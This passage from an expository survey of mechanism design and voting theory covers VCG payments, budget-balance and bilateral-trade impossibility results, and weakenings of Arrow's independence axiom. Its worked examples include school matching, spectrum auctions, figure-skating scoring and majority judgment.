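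To estimate what pupils lost through strategy-proofness and stability, Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues looked for improvements that would have left nobody worse off in 2006–07. About 1,500 pupils, or 1.9%, could have moved to a school they preferred if the city had given up strategy-proofness. Giving up stability too would have helped about 4,300 more, or 5.5%. But about 34,900 pupils would then have had a justified claim to a place at some school they preferred. Most of those claims involved schools that actively rank applicants, and these schools would have had a reason to bypass the match, as they had under the old system.

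The case for accepting the loss is partly practical, because the city can tell families to list schools in their true order and can learn from the lists which schools people want. It has closed some unpopular schools on that basis. The estimated gains also assume that pupils would submit the same lists under a mechanism where lying could get them a better school. That seems doubtful, since parents can easily see which schools are popular and adjust their lists. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues admit, however, that they are less sure how to measure the harm from giving up strategy-proofness, so only the gains have been estimated.

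The loss also varies by city. In Boston, where schools don't actively rank applicants, the same calculation for children starting elementary school showed that giving up strategy-proofness would have helped about seven children. Giving up stability as well would have helped, on average, fewer than one more.

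## Adding payments

Pupils can't normally pay each other for school places. Where payments are possible, a designer can restrict preferences by making an assumption about how people value money. The usual one is that utility is quasi-linear, meaning that it equals the value of the chosen option minus the payment:

uᵢ = vᵢ(a) − pᵢ

Here vᵢ(a) is the monetary value of option a to person i, and pᵢ is the amount i pays, which is negative if i receives money.

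An outcome now consists of an option and a list of payments. Under the assumption, everybody prefers to pay less, nobody cares what others pay, and the sum that would persuade someone to accept b instead of a doesn't depend on how much they have already paid. People can still attach any values to the options themselves, but the assumption rules out most rankings of outcomes, so the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which requires that every ranking be possible, doesn't apply.

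Money also lets people express how strongly they feel, which rankings can't do. One voter might pay $1 to get A instead of B, and another $1,000. Adding these amounts treats a dollar as worth the same to everyone, which is the kind of comparison between people that Arrow refused to make.

### The Groves and Clarke mechanisms

If talk is free, people will exaggerate their values. William Vickrey solved this problem for certain auctions in 1961, and Edward Clarke (1971) and Theodore Groves (1973) solved it for public decisions. In a Groves mechanism, each person reports a value for every option, and the mechanism chooses the option a* with the highest reported total. Person i then pays

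pᵢ = hᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(a*),

where the sum adds up everyone else's reported values for a*, and hᵢ is any amount that depends only on the others' reports.

Honesty is a dominant strategy. Substituting the payment into person i's utility gives

vᵢ(a*) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(a*) − hᵢ.

Person i can't affect hᵢ, so i wants the mechanism to choose the option that maximises the other two terms, which are i's true value plus the others' reported values. If i reports honestly, the mechanism maximises that sum, so i can't do better by lying, whatever the others report.

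Clarke set hᵢ equal to maxₐ Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(a), the highest total value the others could have had if the mechanism had ignored person i. Each person then pays the amount by which their participation reduces everyone else's total value, and pays nothing if it doesn't change the decision. Economists call this version the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism. When it sells a single item, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, because that is what the item was worth to the runner-up.

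### A project for three people

Suppose three people value a project at 50, 30 and 10. They would split its cost of 75 equally, so each person's net value is their value minus 25.

| Person | Value | Net value | Others' total net value | Extra payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 25 | −10 | 10 |
| 2 | 30 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | −15 | 30 | 0 |

The net values add up to 15, so the project goes ahead. Without person 1, the other two would have rejected it, because together they lose 10. Person 1 changes the decision and so pays an extra 10. The project would have gone ahead without person 2 or without person 3, so neither of them pays anything extra.

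Person 3 wants to stop the project but can't gain by exaggerating. Claiming that the project is worth nothing would lower the reported net value only to −25, and the project would still go ahead. To stop it, person 3 would have to report a net loss of more than 30. The other two would then lose their combined gain of 30, so person 3 would have to pay 30 to avoid a loss of 15.

### Why the group can't keep the 10

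Giving person 1's extra payment back to the group would give people a reason to lie. Suppose each of the three gets a third of it. If person 3 reports a net loss of 20 instead of 15, the project still goes ahead, but person 1 now pays 15, and person 3's share rises from 3.33 to 5. If person 2 gets all the money, person 2 can report a net value of 0 instead of 5 and receive 15 instead of 10. Returning the payment to person 1 removes the penalty for exaggerating. If person 1's true net value were only 5, the project would not be worthwhile, but person 1 could claim 25 and get it approved at no extra charge.

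A rebate that depends only on other people's reports would be harmless, since the designer could treat it as part of hᵢ. But no such rebates balance the budget at every profile. Let W be the total net value of the decision. Each person's value enters the payments of the other two, so the payments add up to h₁ + h₂ + h₃ − 2W. A balanced budget therefore requires

h₁ + h₂ + h₃ = 2W

at every profile. Consider the eight profiles in which each person's net value is either 20 or −12. W is 60 if all three have the high value and 28 if two do. Otherwise the project doesn't go ahead and W is 0.

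We add this equation over the profiles with an odd number of high values and subtract it over those with an even number. Since h₁ does not depend on person 1's report, it is the same in any two profiles that differ only in that report. One of the two is added and the other subtracted, so h₁ cancels out, and so do h₂ and h₃. The left side is therefore 0, but the right side is 2(60 − 3 × 28) = −48.

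Laffont and Green (1977), in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, proved that only Groves mechanisms make honesty a dominant strategy and always reach an efficient decision, so a different payment formula can't solve the problem. Their proof allowed for a very wide range of possible values, but Holmstrom (1979) extended the result to narrower ranges that are smoothly connected.

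So the group has to throw the money away or give it to an outsider. This may not matter much in a large group. In 1976 the same two economists showed that, for a decision between two options with randomly sampled values, the expected imbalance can become negligible as the group grows.

### Balancing the budget with beliefs

A designer can avoid the waste by settling for weaker incentives. *Incentives and Incomplete Information* (d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, 1979) showed that the budget can balance if honesty only has to be a Bayesian equilibrium and people's beliefs meet a compatibility condition. The simplest case is when people's values are independent.

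In a Groves mechanism, person i receives the others' actual total value, apart from the term hᵢ. In the Bayesian mechanism, i receives eᵢ, the total value the others would get on average, given i's report. The others pay this amount in equal shares. Every payment goes to another member, so the budget always balances. Since eᵢ depends only on i's own report, nobody can lower their contribution to someone else's payment by lying.

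Suppose each of the three people is equally likely to have a net value of 20 or −12. If someone reports 20, the project goes ahead unless both of the others have low values. The others' combined value is 40 with probability 1/4 and 8 with probability 1/2, so e is 14. If someone reports −12, the project goes ahead only if both of the others have high values, so e is 10. When two people report 20 and one reports −12, each of the two receives 14 and contributes 12, while the third receives 10 and contributes 14, so the net payments are +2, +2 and −4.

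The weakness is that the designer calculates these amounts from assumed probabilities. Reporting 20 always brings in 4 more than reporting −12. Someone with a net value of −12 who is 90% sure that each of the others has a high value will lie, because the lie brings in 4 and makes an unwanted project 18 percentage points more likely, at an expected cost of 2.16. *Public-Good Provision with Macro Uncertainty about Preferences* (Hellwig, 2021) generalises the mechanism to achieve both efficiency and balance, but the generalised version can't do so once a weak robustness requirement applies.

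The mechanism also relies on compulsory participation. Before learning the others' values, someone with a net value of −12 expects to lose 3 from the project and 2 in payments. That person would prefer to stay out if that meant no project and no payments.

### Trade between a buyer and a seller

Unlike a town's residents, a buyer and a seller can't be made to take part. Suppose a seller values a painting at 40 and a buyer values it at 60. Under VCG, the buyer pays 40, the value the seller gives up, and the seller receives 60, the value the buyer gains, so someone else has to supply the missing 20. Vickrey noticed this problem in 1961.

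Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that weakening the incentives to Bayesian equilibrium doesn't help here. In their model, each side knows only its own value. The two values are independent, and each can fall anywhere in an interval that overlaps with the other's. Without a subsidy, no mechanism can then do all of the following:

- make honesty a Bayesian equilibrium,
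- ensure that neither side ever expects to lose by taking part,
- produce a sale whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller, and only then.

If both values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the smallest sufficient subsidy is 1/6, which equals the average gain from efficient trade.

The loss without a subsidy is much smaller. The best mechanism in this example produces a sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4, which achieves 27/32 of the possible gain, or about 84%. A simple game does this by having both sides name a price and trade halfway between the two if the buyer's is higher. In equilibrium, the seller asks for more than the object is worth to them when that value is below 3/4, and the buyer offers less than it is worth to them when that value is above 1/4, so they miss the least valuable trades.

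A fixed price of 1/2, which either side can refuse, achieves 75% of the gains from trade and makes honesty a dominant strategy. More generally, McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, found that the loss is at most half of those gains when the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value.

The theorem depends on its assumptions about values. If the seller's value can only be 1 or 4 and the buyer's can only be 0 or 3, each equally likely, a fixed price of 2 is efficient. The theorem also depends on quasi-linear utility. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that efficient trade is possible if people are sufficiently averse to risk, or if their wealth has a strong enough effect on their willingness to pay.

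### Roberts' theorem

A designer might accept these costs but want a rule that doesn't simply maximise total value. Kevin Roberts showed in 1979 how little choice there is. Suppose there are at least three options, people can attach any values to them, and every option wins at some profile. If some system of payments makes honesty a dominant strategy, the rule must choose the option that maximises

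Σ λᵢvᵢ(a) − κ(a).

The weights λᵢ can't be negative or all zero, and κ(a) is a fixed handicap for each option. Economists call such rules affine maximizers. The designer has to set the weights and handicaps in advance. Conversely, when all the weights are positive, a version of the Groves payments makes any such rule truthful.

This is the counterpart of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem for quasi-linear utility. A truthful rule has to follow one person when there are no payments, but with payments a dictatorship is only the special case in which one person has all the weight and no option has a handicap. If all the weights are equal and there are no handicaps, the rule maximises total value, as VCG does.

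Mishra and Sen (2010), in *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality*, prove a version of the theorem that shows how close it is to Arrow's. They assume neutrality, so the rule treats all options alike and the handicaps disappear. Each option then amounts to a list of the values people attach to it. They show that a truthful rule ranks these lists consistently and compares two options using only the values people attach to those two, much as IIA requires. The ranking also satisfies weak Pareto, and it doesn't change if every person's values for both options rise by the same amount. Together with continuity, these properties imply that the rule compares weighted sums.

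Roberts' theorem doesn't cover the project example, which has only two options. Majority voting on whether to build is truthful without any payments, although it ignores how much people care. *Affine Maximizers in Domains with Selfish Valuations* (Nath and Sen, 2015) notes that other truthful rules exist in auctions where bidders care only about what they receive. Mishra and Sen give an example of another such rule when all values must lie between 0 and 1.

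### Willingness to pay and wealth

The 15 that person 3 loses might be a week's food, while person 1 might be rich enough that gaining 25 hardly matters. VCG still approves the project, because it measures value by willingness to pay, which depends on wealth.

Roberts' weights are a partial remedy. If the designer gave person 3 three times the weight of the others because of person 3's low income, the weighted total would be 25 + 5 − 45 = −15, and the project would not go ahead. But the designer would have to justify the weights and set them without using the reported values.

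Wealth can also undermine the efficiency argument. In *Thirteen Reasons Why the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Process Is Not Practical*, Rothkopf (2007) describes advising a bidder who valued a spectrum licence at $85 million but could finance only $65 million. The bidder stopped at $65 million, and the seller could not have known that the licence was worth more to that bidder. A rival who valued it at $70 million and had the cash would have won despite valuing it less.

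### Why auction designers have avoided VCG

Another reason for sellers of several items to avoid VCG is that it can raise very little money. Ausubel and Milgrom, in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, imagine an auction of two spectrum licences. One bidder would pay $2 billion for the pair and nothing for a single licence. Two others would each pay $2 billion for one licence. VCG gives these two a licence each and charges them nothing, because neither makes the other bidders worse off. If one of them dropped out, the seller would receive $2 billion. Ausubel and Milgrom think this defect rules out VCG for most practical uses.

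Even losing bidders can profit by colluding. If the two smaller bidders valued a licence at only $0.5 billion each, they should lose. But if both bid $2 billion, both win and pay nothing. A single company could do the same by bidding under two names. The project example has a similar weakness. If person 2 reports a net value of 16 instead of 5, the project no longer depends on person 1, who then avoids the extra payment of 10. Person 2 loses nothing by lying and could ask person 1 for a share of the savings.

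These auction problems disappear if every bidder treats the licences as substitutes. If the large bidder were willing to pay $1 billion for each licence separately, the two winners in the original example would each pay $1 billion.

Other objections are more practical. A bidder may need to value every combination of items, and ten items have 1,023 combinations. Computing the best allocation can also be infeasible, and Rothkopf notes that an approximate solution destroys the incentive to bid honestly. Honest bids also reveal sensitive information. If a construction firm wins a contract with a bid of $100 million and is paid the runner-up's price of $150 million, its banks and unions will know that it has $50 million to spare. An auctioneer can also raise the price by inventing a bid just below the winner's. Rothkopf cites a documented case of an auctioneer cheating in a second-price auction.

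In 2007 Rothkopf knew of no general VCG auction in real commerce. Complexity can't fully explain this, because Chile has bought school milk and London has bought bus services through auctions that accept bids on packages but don't use VCG payments.

More recently, governments have increasingly sold spectrum through the combinatorial clock auction, in which bidders respond to rising prices before submitting final package bids. Levin and Skrzypacz (2014), in *Are Dynamic Vickrey Auctions Practical?*, found that this auction has equilibria in which bidders ask for less or more than they want, and others in which they act to harm their rivals. But by 2014 Facebook was using VCG to sell advertising. An advertiser who wants at most one slot on a page treats the slots as substitutes, so the zero-revenue problem of the licence auction doesn't arise.

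## Weakening independence of irrelevant alternatives

Elections seldom allow payments, and their organisers can't guarantee that voters' rankings will fit a line. *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method for Final Four* (Holliday, 2025) observes that no ranked voting method in practical use satisfies IIA. The methods differ in how far they depart from it, and several theorists have looked for a weaker axiom that keeps IIA's appeal.

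### The dispute over IIA

Arrow's first argument for IIA was the story of a candidate who dies after the vote. The philosopher Bengt Hansson objected in 1973 that Arrow had confused IIA with a different condition, since nobody's ranking changes in the story. Georges Bordes and Nicolaus Tideman took Arrow's side in 1991. Whoever is right about what Arrow meant, a committee can deal with a death without IIA by striking out the name and counting the ballots again, under Borda or any other rule.

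In the 1963 edition of his book, Arrow added an argument for IIA based on what society can observe. Society could in principle observe people's preferences among available options, but not their preferences about unavailable ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing Hansson, finds this insufficient because the argument only supports ignoring unavailable options. When a rule compares two options, IIA also forbids it to use preferences about a third option that is available.

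The political theorist Gerry Mackie made a similar point about the word "irrelevant". The encyclopedia illustrates it with the 2000 American presidential election. Voters' opinions of Abraham Lincoln had no bearing on whether they collectively preferred Al Gore to George W. Bush. IIA treats their opinions of Ralph Nader the same way, although Nader was on the ballot and those opinions were as observable as any others.

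Spoilers provide a better argument for the axiom. *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (Maskin, 2024) gives an example based on the 2016 Republican primaries.

| Share of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Trump | Kasich | Rubio |
| 25% | Rubio | Kasich | Trump |
| 35% | Kasich | Trump | Rubio |

Under plurality, Trump wins with 40% of the vote, even though 60% of voters prefer Kasich to Trump. If the voters who rank Rubio first moved him to last, Kasich would win with 60%. No voter would have changed how they rank Kasich relative to Trump, so IIA rules out this reversal.

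Iain McLean defended IIA by arguing that voting methods without it are grossly open to manipulation. But keeping IIA doesn't by itself prevent manipulation. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies whether or not a rule satisfies IIA, so all the voting rules below are open to strategic voting once they have a way to break ties.

IIA also prevents a rule for dividing goods from taking account of envy, as the economist Marc Fleurbaey showed in 2007. Suppose Ann has ten apples and two oranges, and Bob has three apples and eleven oranges. A planner considers moving one apple and one orange from Bob to Ann. Both want more fruit, so Ann favours the transfer and Bob opposes it, whatever their tastes. But depending on their tastes, the transfer could make Bob envy Ann when neither envied the other before, or it could end Ann's envy of Bob and leave neither envying the other.

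A rule that favours envy-free divisions must oppose the transfer in the first case and support it in the second, but IIA forbids this because Ann's and Bob's preferences about the transfer are the same in both. Fleurbaey recommends a weaker condition that also lets the comparison depend on which other options each person finds exactly as good as either of the two being compared.

### Counting the options in between

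Borda violates IIA because C's position can determine the order of A and B, as it did when two of the committee's BCA voters switched to BAC. Maskin defends this sensitivity to C's position on the grounds that a voter who ranks C between B and A probably prefers B to A more strongly than one who ranks B directly above A.

In this argument, a spectator knows a voter's ranking but has no other way to tell the options apart. If the voter values the three options at 10, 6 and 0, the gap between A and B is 10 when C lies between them and 4 or 6 otherwise. For any distribution of values that treats the options symmetrically, the gap is also larger on average when C lies between them.

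Modified IIA lets the collective ranking of x and y depend on how many options each voter ranks between them. If each voter ranks x and y in the same order in two profiles, with the same number of options between them, the collective ranking of x and y must be the same in both. *A modified version of Arrow's IIA condition* (Maskin, 2020) gives an earlier version, which applies only when the options in between are also the same. Requiring only the same number makes the axiom stronger, because it applies to more pairs of profiles.

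Maskin proved that the Borda count is the only social welfare function that satisfies modified IIA and six other conditions. All seven conditions are needed, because for each one, some other rule satisfies the remaining six.

| Condition | Requirement | Rule that fails only this |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule ranks the options at every profile of strict rankings | Pairwise majority |
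| Modified IIA | As above | Runoff voting |
| Anonymity | Swapping ballots between voters changes nothing | Borda with unequal voter weights |
| Neutrality | Relabelling the options relabels the result | Borda with bonus points for one option |
| Positive responsiveness | If x rises against y on some ballots, x doesn't fall against y collectively, and a tie breaks in favour of x | Declaring everything tied |
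| Ranking consistency | If separate groups all produce the same strict ranking, its top option also wins when they combine | A rule devised by Gabriel Gendler |
| Continuity | The profiles at which x ranks at least as high as y form a closed set | Borda with altered results at certain ties |

These conditions imply weak Pareto and non-dictatorship. Maskin requires positive responsiveness only at profiles where every voter ranks x or y first, so that even plurality rule satisfies it. Unrestricted domain and modified IIA then extend positive responsiveness to all profiles. The theorem assumes a continuum of voters, and Maskin leaves open how far it extends to finite groups.

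The committee's three ballots show the central idea of the proof. Suppose a third of a large electorate holds each of ABC, BCA and CAB. If A ranked above B, symmetry would also put B above C and C above A, which is a cycle. So A and B must tie. The ABC and CAB voters both rank A immediately above B, so under modified IIA it doesn't matter how those two thirds divide between the two ballots. By positive responsiveness, A ranks above B if more than two thirds of voters prefer it, and below B if fewer do. On the committee, seven of eleven prefer A, just short of two thirds, so B comes first.

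With three options, ranking consistency is essential. Gendler's *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (2024) constructs a rule that satisfies the other conditions and weak Pareto but can disagree sharply with Borda. The rule divides the six rankings into two families, one containing ABC, BCA and CAB and the other containing ACB, CBA and BAC. It multiplies each voter's Borda points by a weight equal to 2 plus the share of the electorate in that voter's family.

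Suppose 42% of voters rank the alternatives ABC, 38% BCA and 20% ACB. Per hundred voters, Borda gives A 124 points and B 118. Gendler's rule gives the first two groups a weight of 2.8 and the third 2.2, so B wins by 330.4 to 323.2, even though 62% of voters rank A first. Few people would want such a rule, but its existence shows that Borda's uniqueness here doesn't follow from modified IIA alone.

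With four or more options, however, Gendler (2025) proved in *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* that only the Borda count satisfies unrestricted domain, modified IIA, anonymity, neutrality and weak Pareto for an infinite electorate. With finitely many voters, the first four conditions allow only Borda, Borda reversed and a universal tie. So a designer who accepts modified IIA for four or more options, and wants to treat all voters equally and all options equally, has in effect chosen Borda.

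That makes the argument about intensity more important, but the argument has a weakness. Maskin justifies the spectator's ignorance by supposing that society adopts the rule before anyone knows the options, but once people know the rule, they can choose what to nominate. Suppose A's supporters on the committee nominate A′, a near copy that everyone ranks just below A. The ballots become AA′BC, BCAA′ and CAA′B. With 3 points for first place, A gets 23 and B gets 17, so A wins instead of B. Seven voters now rank an extra option between A and B, although nobody's preferences have become stronger.

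Modified IIA rules out spoilers like the one in Maskin's example, where an option reverses the ranking of two others by moving from the bottom of some ballots to the top, because that option is never ranked between the other two. But an option can still reverse the ranking of two others by moving between them, as C does when the committee's BCA voters rank it between B and A instead of last.

Strategic voters can use the same effect, as the ABC voters did earlier by reporting ACB. Ramon Lull in the thirteenth century and Nicholas of Cusa in the fifteenth both proposed this kind of count and recommended that voters first swear to be honest. Borda is said to have replied to critics that his scheme was meant for honest people.

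### Kemeny's rule and local independence

In 1988 the economist Peyton Young proposed a different weakening, called local independence. If options occupy consecutive places in the collective ranking, their order must stay the same when all the other options are removed. A last-placed option can therefore never affect the order of those above it. Borda fails this test on the committee, where removing C from the ranking BAC puts A above B.

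A rule that the mathematician John Kemeny proposed in 1959 satisfies a weakened form of independence of irrelevant alternatives. It selects the collective ranking that agrees with the largest number of voters' pairwise preferences.

| Ranking | A and B | B and C | A and C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 7 | 9 | 5 | 21 |
| BCA | 4 | 9 | 6 | 19 |
| BAC | 4 | 9 | 5 | 18 |
| CAB | 7 | 2 | 6 | 15 |
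| ACB | 7 | 2 | 5 | 14 |
| CBA | 4 | 2 | 6 | 12 |

So the committee's ranking is ABC. It overrides the 6-to-5 majority for C over A, which is the narrowest of the three.

Kemeny's rule satisfies local independence because rearranging a consecutive block of the ranking affects only the comparisons inside that block. An order with more agreements within the block would therefore also raise the total for the whole ranking. Young showed that it is the only ranking rule that satisfies local independence, anonymity, neutrality, weak Pareto and a consistency condition for merging electorates.

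Local independence does not protect the ranking when the removed option lies between two others. If B withdraws from the committee's list, A and C change places, and C wins 6 to 5. A committee that can't be sure its middle candidates will stay in the race should count this as a drawback.

Voters can also gain by lying. If the four BCA voters are honest, they get A, their least favourite option. If they all report CBA, C beats both A and B by 6 to 5 and comes first, which they prefer to A. Computation is also a practical drawback, because ten options have about 3.6 million possible rankings and nobody knows an algorithm that is fast in every case.

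### Split Cycle and irrelevant defeats

Wesley Holliday and Eric Pacuit designed Split Cycle to find winners rather than a full ranking. It works as follows:

1. Compare every pair of options by majority and note the margin of each win.
2. In each majority cycle, mark the win or wins with the smallest margin.
3. Discard all the marked wins. Any option that no remaining win counts against is a winner.

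On the committee, A beats B by a margin of 3, B beats C by 7, and C beats A by 1. Split Cycle discards C's win over A, so A is undefeated and wins. With three options and no tied votes, many other methods give the same result. Holliday notes that these methods elect the option that beats every other, if there is one, and otherwise the option with the smallest loss.

Split Cycle satisfies immunity to spoilers, which means that if candidate x would win without y in the race, and a majority prefers x to y, then adding y cannot make x lose unless y wins. For example, if Gore would have beaten Bush in a two-way vote and a majority preferred Gore to Nader, then under Split Cycle Nader's candidacy could not have made Gore lose unless Nader won.

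Immunity to spoilers doesn't rule out every case in which a losing option affects the result. In the committee's vote, C would win if B were absent but loses when B is present, even though B doesn't win either. The condition permits this because nine of the eleven members prefer B to C. The exception is reasonable given the size of that majority, but C's supporters could still complain that C lost only because B was on the ballot.

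Voters can also still manipulate Split Cycle. The four BCA voters can elect C by reporting CBA, as they can under Kemeny's rule. With four or more options, Split Cycle can leave several winners even when no two margins are equal, so it needs a tie-breaking rule.

Holliday's paper on elections with four finalists, such as Alaska's, uses another weakening of IIA, independence of irrelevant defeats, which the economist Ariel Rubinstein introduced in 1980. This condition allows the comparison of A and B to depend on how each performs against C and D, but not on how C and D perform against each other. With only three options, it imposes no restriction, because every other comparison involves A or B.

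Holliday recommends electing the candidate with the most head-to-head wins and, if several tie, the one among them with the smallest loss. On the committee, each option has one win and A has the smallest loss, so the method again elects A. This method satisfies independence of irrelevant defeats, but a variant that breaks ties by first looking for a candidate who beats all the others in the tied group does not.

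Suppose A beats B and D, B beats C and D, C beats A, and D beats C. A and B tie with two wins each, and the variant elects A because A beats B, even though A's loss to C is larger than B's loss to A. If C beat D instead, C would also have two wins. None of the three would beat both of the others, so the variant would elect B if B had the smallest loss. A would then lose because voters changed their minds about C and D. Holliday's method elects B in both cases.

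For up to four candidates, when no two margins are equal, Holliday's method is the only one that satisfies independence of irrelevant defeats and four other axioms. Holliday concedes that one of those four axioms is less compelling than the rest. It excludes candidate A if some candidate B beats A and also beats everyone A beats, by at least as large a margin as A does. The axiom can therefore exclude a candidate whose losses are all small.

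These differences would rarely affect a public election. Among more than 300 American elections with ranked ballots and at least three candidates, Holliday knows of only two in which no candidate beat all the others.

### Relaxing IIA and ordering together

Borda and Kemeny can both reverse a comparison completely. Kemeny's rule ranks A above C for the committee, but it would rank C above A if everyone moved B to the bottom of their ballot. The weak IIA axiom forbids only such reversals. If every voter's preference between x and y is the same at two profiles, the rule may not rank x above y at one and y above x at the other, though it may rank x above y at one and leave them unranked at the other.

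*Escaping Arrow's Theorem* (Holliday and Kelley, 2021) points out that weakening IIA this far, while keeping social ordering, still leads to impossibility theorems. Suppose three voters cast the ballots ABCD, BCDA and CDAB. Two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, two prefer D to A, and all three prefer C to D. Assume the rule follows the majority on any pair when everyone ranks the other two options last. Weak IIA then prevents it from reversing any of these four majorities, so it must follow them or declare ties. The only ordering that does so ties all four options, which violates weak Pareto because everyone prefers C to D.

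Relaxing only social ordering leads to the oligarchies and vetoes described earlier. Holliday and Kelley therefore relax both axioms. In their Advantage-Standard model, x ranks strictly above y exactly when

Advantage(x, y) > Standard(x, y).

The advantage depends only on how voters rank x and y. It might be the margin of votes, in which case y's advantage over x is the negative of x's advantage over y. The standard depends only on the rest of the profile and can't be negative, so two options can never each rank above the other. Holliday and Kelley accept what IIA implies about advantages, but reject its assumption that the standard is the same in every context.

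In one profile of three voters, two rank the options ABC and one ranks them BAC, so it seems reasonable to rank A above B. In a second profile, the ballots are ABC, BCA and CAB. A has the same 2-to-1 lead over B, but a rule that treats voters and options alike can't rank A above B on that basis without also ranking B above C and C above A, which is a cycle. The standard for ranking one option above another therefore has to be higher in the second profile.

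Split Cycle fits the model. Its standard for ranking x above y is the strength of the strongest chain of majority wins leading from y back to x, where a chain's strength is its smallest margin. If there is no such chain, the standard is zero. On the committee, C's advantage over A is 1. But A beats B by 3 and B beats C by 7, so the standard is 3 and C doesn't rank above A. A's advantage over B is 3, and the chain back through C has strength 1, so A ranks above B. In the example with three voters and four options, Split Cycle keeps only the unanimous preference for C over D.

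Holliday and Kelley show that a variant of the Ranked Pairs method and a rule based on covering also fit the model. The covering rule ranks x above y only if x beats y and everything that y beats. It leaves the committee's three options unranked.

The designer gives up a complete ranking. Under Split Cycle, A ranks above B on the committee, but A does not rank above C, nor C above B. Even a ranking that allows ties could not have that pattern. For a group that wants a ranking, leaving A and C unranked is more cautious than reversing them. A group that only wants a winner gains less, because A is the sole undefeated option and C still loses because of B. The model also does not prevent strategic voting, since the BCA voters' lie still works.

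### Figure skating

At the 1995 world figure skating championships, the performance of a skater who finished fourth reversed the order of two others. The judges' marks served only to rank the skaters in each programme, and officials combined these rankings into placings. Each skater's total was half the short programme placing plus the free skate placing, and the lowest total won.

Nicole Bobek had come first in the short programme and Surya Bonaly fourth. Before Michelle Kwan skated, Bonaly was second in the free skate and Bobek third. Bobek's total was 0.5 + 3 = 3.5 and Bonaly's was 2 + 2 = 4, so Bobek was ahead. Kwan then placed third in the free skate, which pushed Bobek down to fourth and raised her total to 4.5. Bonaly won the silver medal behind Chen Lu, although no judge had changed their mind about Bobek and Bonaly.

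In 1998 the International Skating Union changed how it combined the judges' rankings within each programme. The old method gave each skater roughly the median of the judges' placings. The new one compared skaters in pairs, ranked them by their number of majority wins, and broke ties by the total number of judges in their favour across all comparisons. That total is a Borda score, so the new method gave less protection than the median against a judge who placed a rival unfairly low.

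It also left the cause of the 1995 reversal in place, because officials still added placings from the two programmes. At the 2002 Olympics, Kwan was ahead of Sarah Hughes by 2.5 to 3 with only Irina Slutskaya left to skate. Slutskaya came second in the free skate, which moved Kwan down to third and raised her total to 3.5. That put Kwan behind Hughes, who won the gold medal.

The union adopted a points system in 2004, after a judging scandal in the pairs event at the same Olympics. Judges now grade each element and several overall qualities of a performance, and the skater with the most points across both programmes wins. Once the judges have given their marks, a later skater can't reverse the order of two earlier ones. However, a judge who uses the whole scale now has more influence on the result than a cautious one, a difference that converting marks to rankings had removed.

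## Asking for grades or utilities as well as rankings

Figure skating now uses judges' marks directly instead of turning them into rankings first. A committee can collect similar information by asking members to grade every option Excellent, Good, Fair, Poor or Reject. Grades can show whether a member who prefers A to B finds B nearly as good or unacceptable. Maskin could only infer this from the number of options the member ranks between A and B.

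### Median grading

Median grading ranks options by their median grade, which is the middle one when an option's grades are listed from best to worst. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that, for an odd number of voters (at least three), median grading satisfies all five of Arrow's axioms, restated for grades.

The rule works for any combination of grades, and it never produces a cycle because the grades come in a fixed order. It satisfies IIA, which now requires the comparison of x and y to depend only on people's grades for x and y. It also satisfies weak Pareto. At least six of the eleven committee members give y its median grade or better. If everyone grades x above y, those members all grade x above y's median, so x has a higher median. Nobody is a dictator, because if one member grades A Excellent and B Poor while the other ten do the reverse, B ranks above A.

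This doesn't contradict Arrow's theorem, because the restated IIA lets the result depend on more than rankings. In the two gradings below, each member ranks the options as before, but some grades differ.

| Voters | First grading | Second grading |
|---|---|---|
| 5 ABC | A Excellent, B Fair, C Reject | A Excellent, B Good, C Reject |
| 4 BCA | B Excellent, C Fair, A Reject | B Excellent, C Fair, A Reject |
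| 2 CAB | C Excellent, A Good, B Fair | C Excellent, A Fair, B Poor |
| **Medians** | **A Good, B Fair, C Fair** | **A Fair, B Good, C Fair** |

A wins the first and B the second. A rule that used only rankings would have to give the same result both times.

In a 2012 interview quoted by the encyclopedia, Arrow described ballots on which voters sort candidates into three or four classes, such as good and bad. He said that his theorem did not cover such ballots, and that this approach "changes the nature of voting".

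### Majority judgment

Median grading often produces ties, as between B and C in the first grading. *A theory of measuring, electing, and ranking* (Balinski and Laraki, 2007) proposes majority judgment, a method that breaks these ties. It removes one copy of the shared median grade from each tied option, compares the medians of the remaining grades, and repeats until they differ. When the number of grades is even, it uses the lower of the two middle ones. An option with two grades of Good therefore ranks above one with an Excellent and a Fair.

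In the first grading, B and C each have ten grades left after losing one Fair. The sixth-best of these is Fair for B but Reject for C, so the committee's ranking is ABC. In the second grading, the same procedure puts A above C, so the ranking is BAC. Two options remain tied only if their grades are identical.

*Majority Judgment vs. Majority Rule* (Balinski and Laraki, 2017) gives a shortcut for ranking candidates with the same median grade when the electorate is large. In a poll before the 2012 French presidential election, François Hollande and François Bayrou both had a median of Good. Hollande had 45.1% of his grades above Good and 43.3% below it, while Bayrou had 34.1% above and 40.7% below. The largest of these four shares decides the order, and it is Hollande's 45.1% above Good, so he ranks above Bayrou.

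Honest grading is a dominant strategy for judges who only want an option's final grade to be as close as possible to the one they think it deserves, for the same reason as with median rules on a line. But voters usually care about who wins. In the first grading, the four BCA voters can raise their grade for C from Fair to Excellent, which gives C a median of Excellent and defeats A, their least favourite. Gibbard's result on game forms means that no reasonable grading method can rule out strategic voting. Balinski and Laraki prove a weaker guarantee for majority judgment: a voter who wants to reverse the order of two options may be able to lower the leader's final grade or raise its rival's, but not both.

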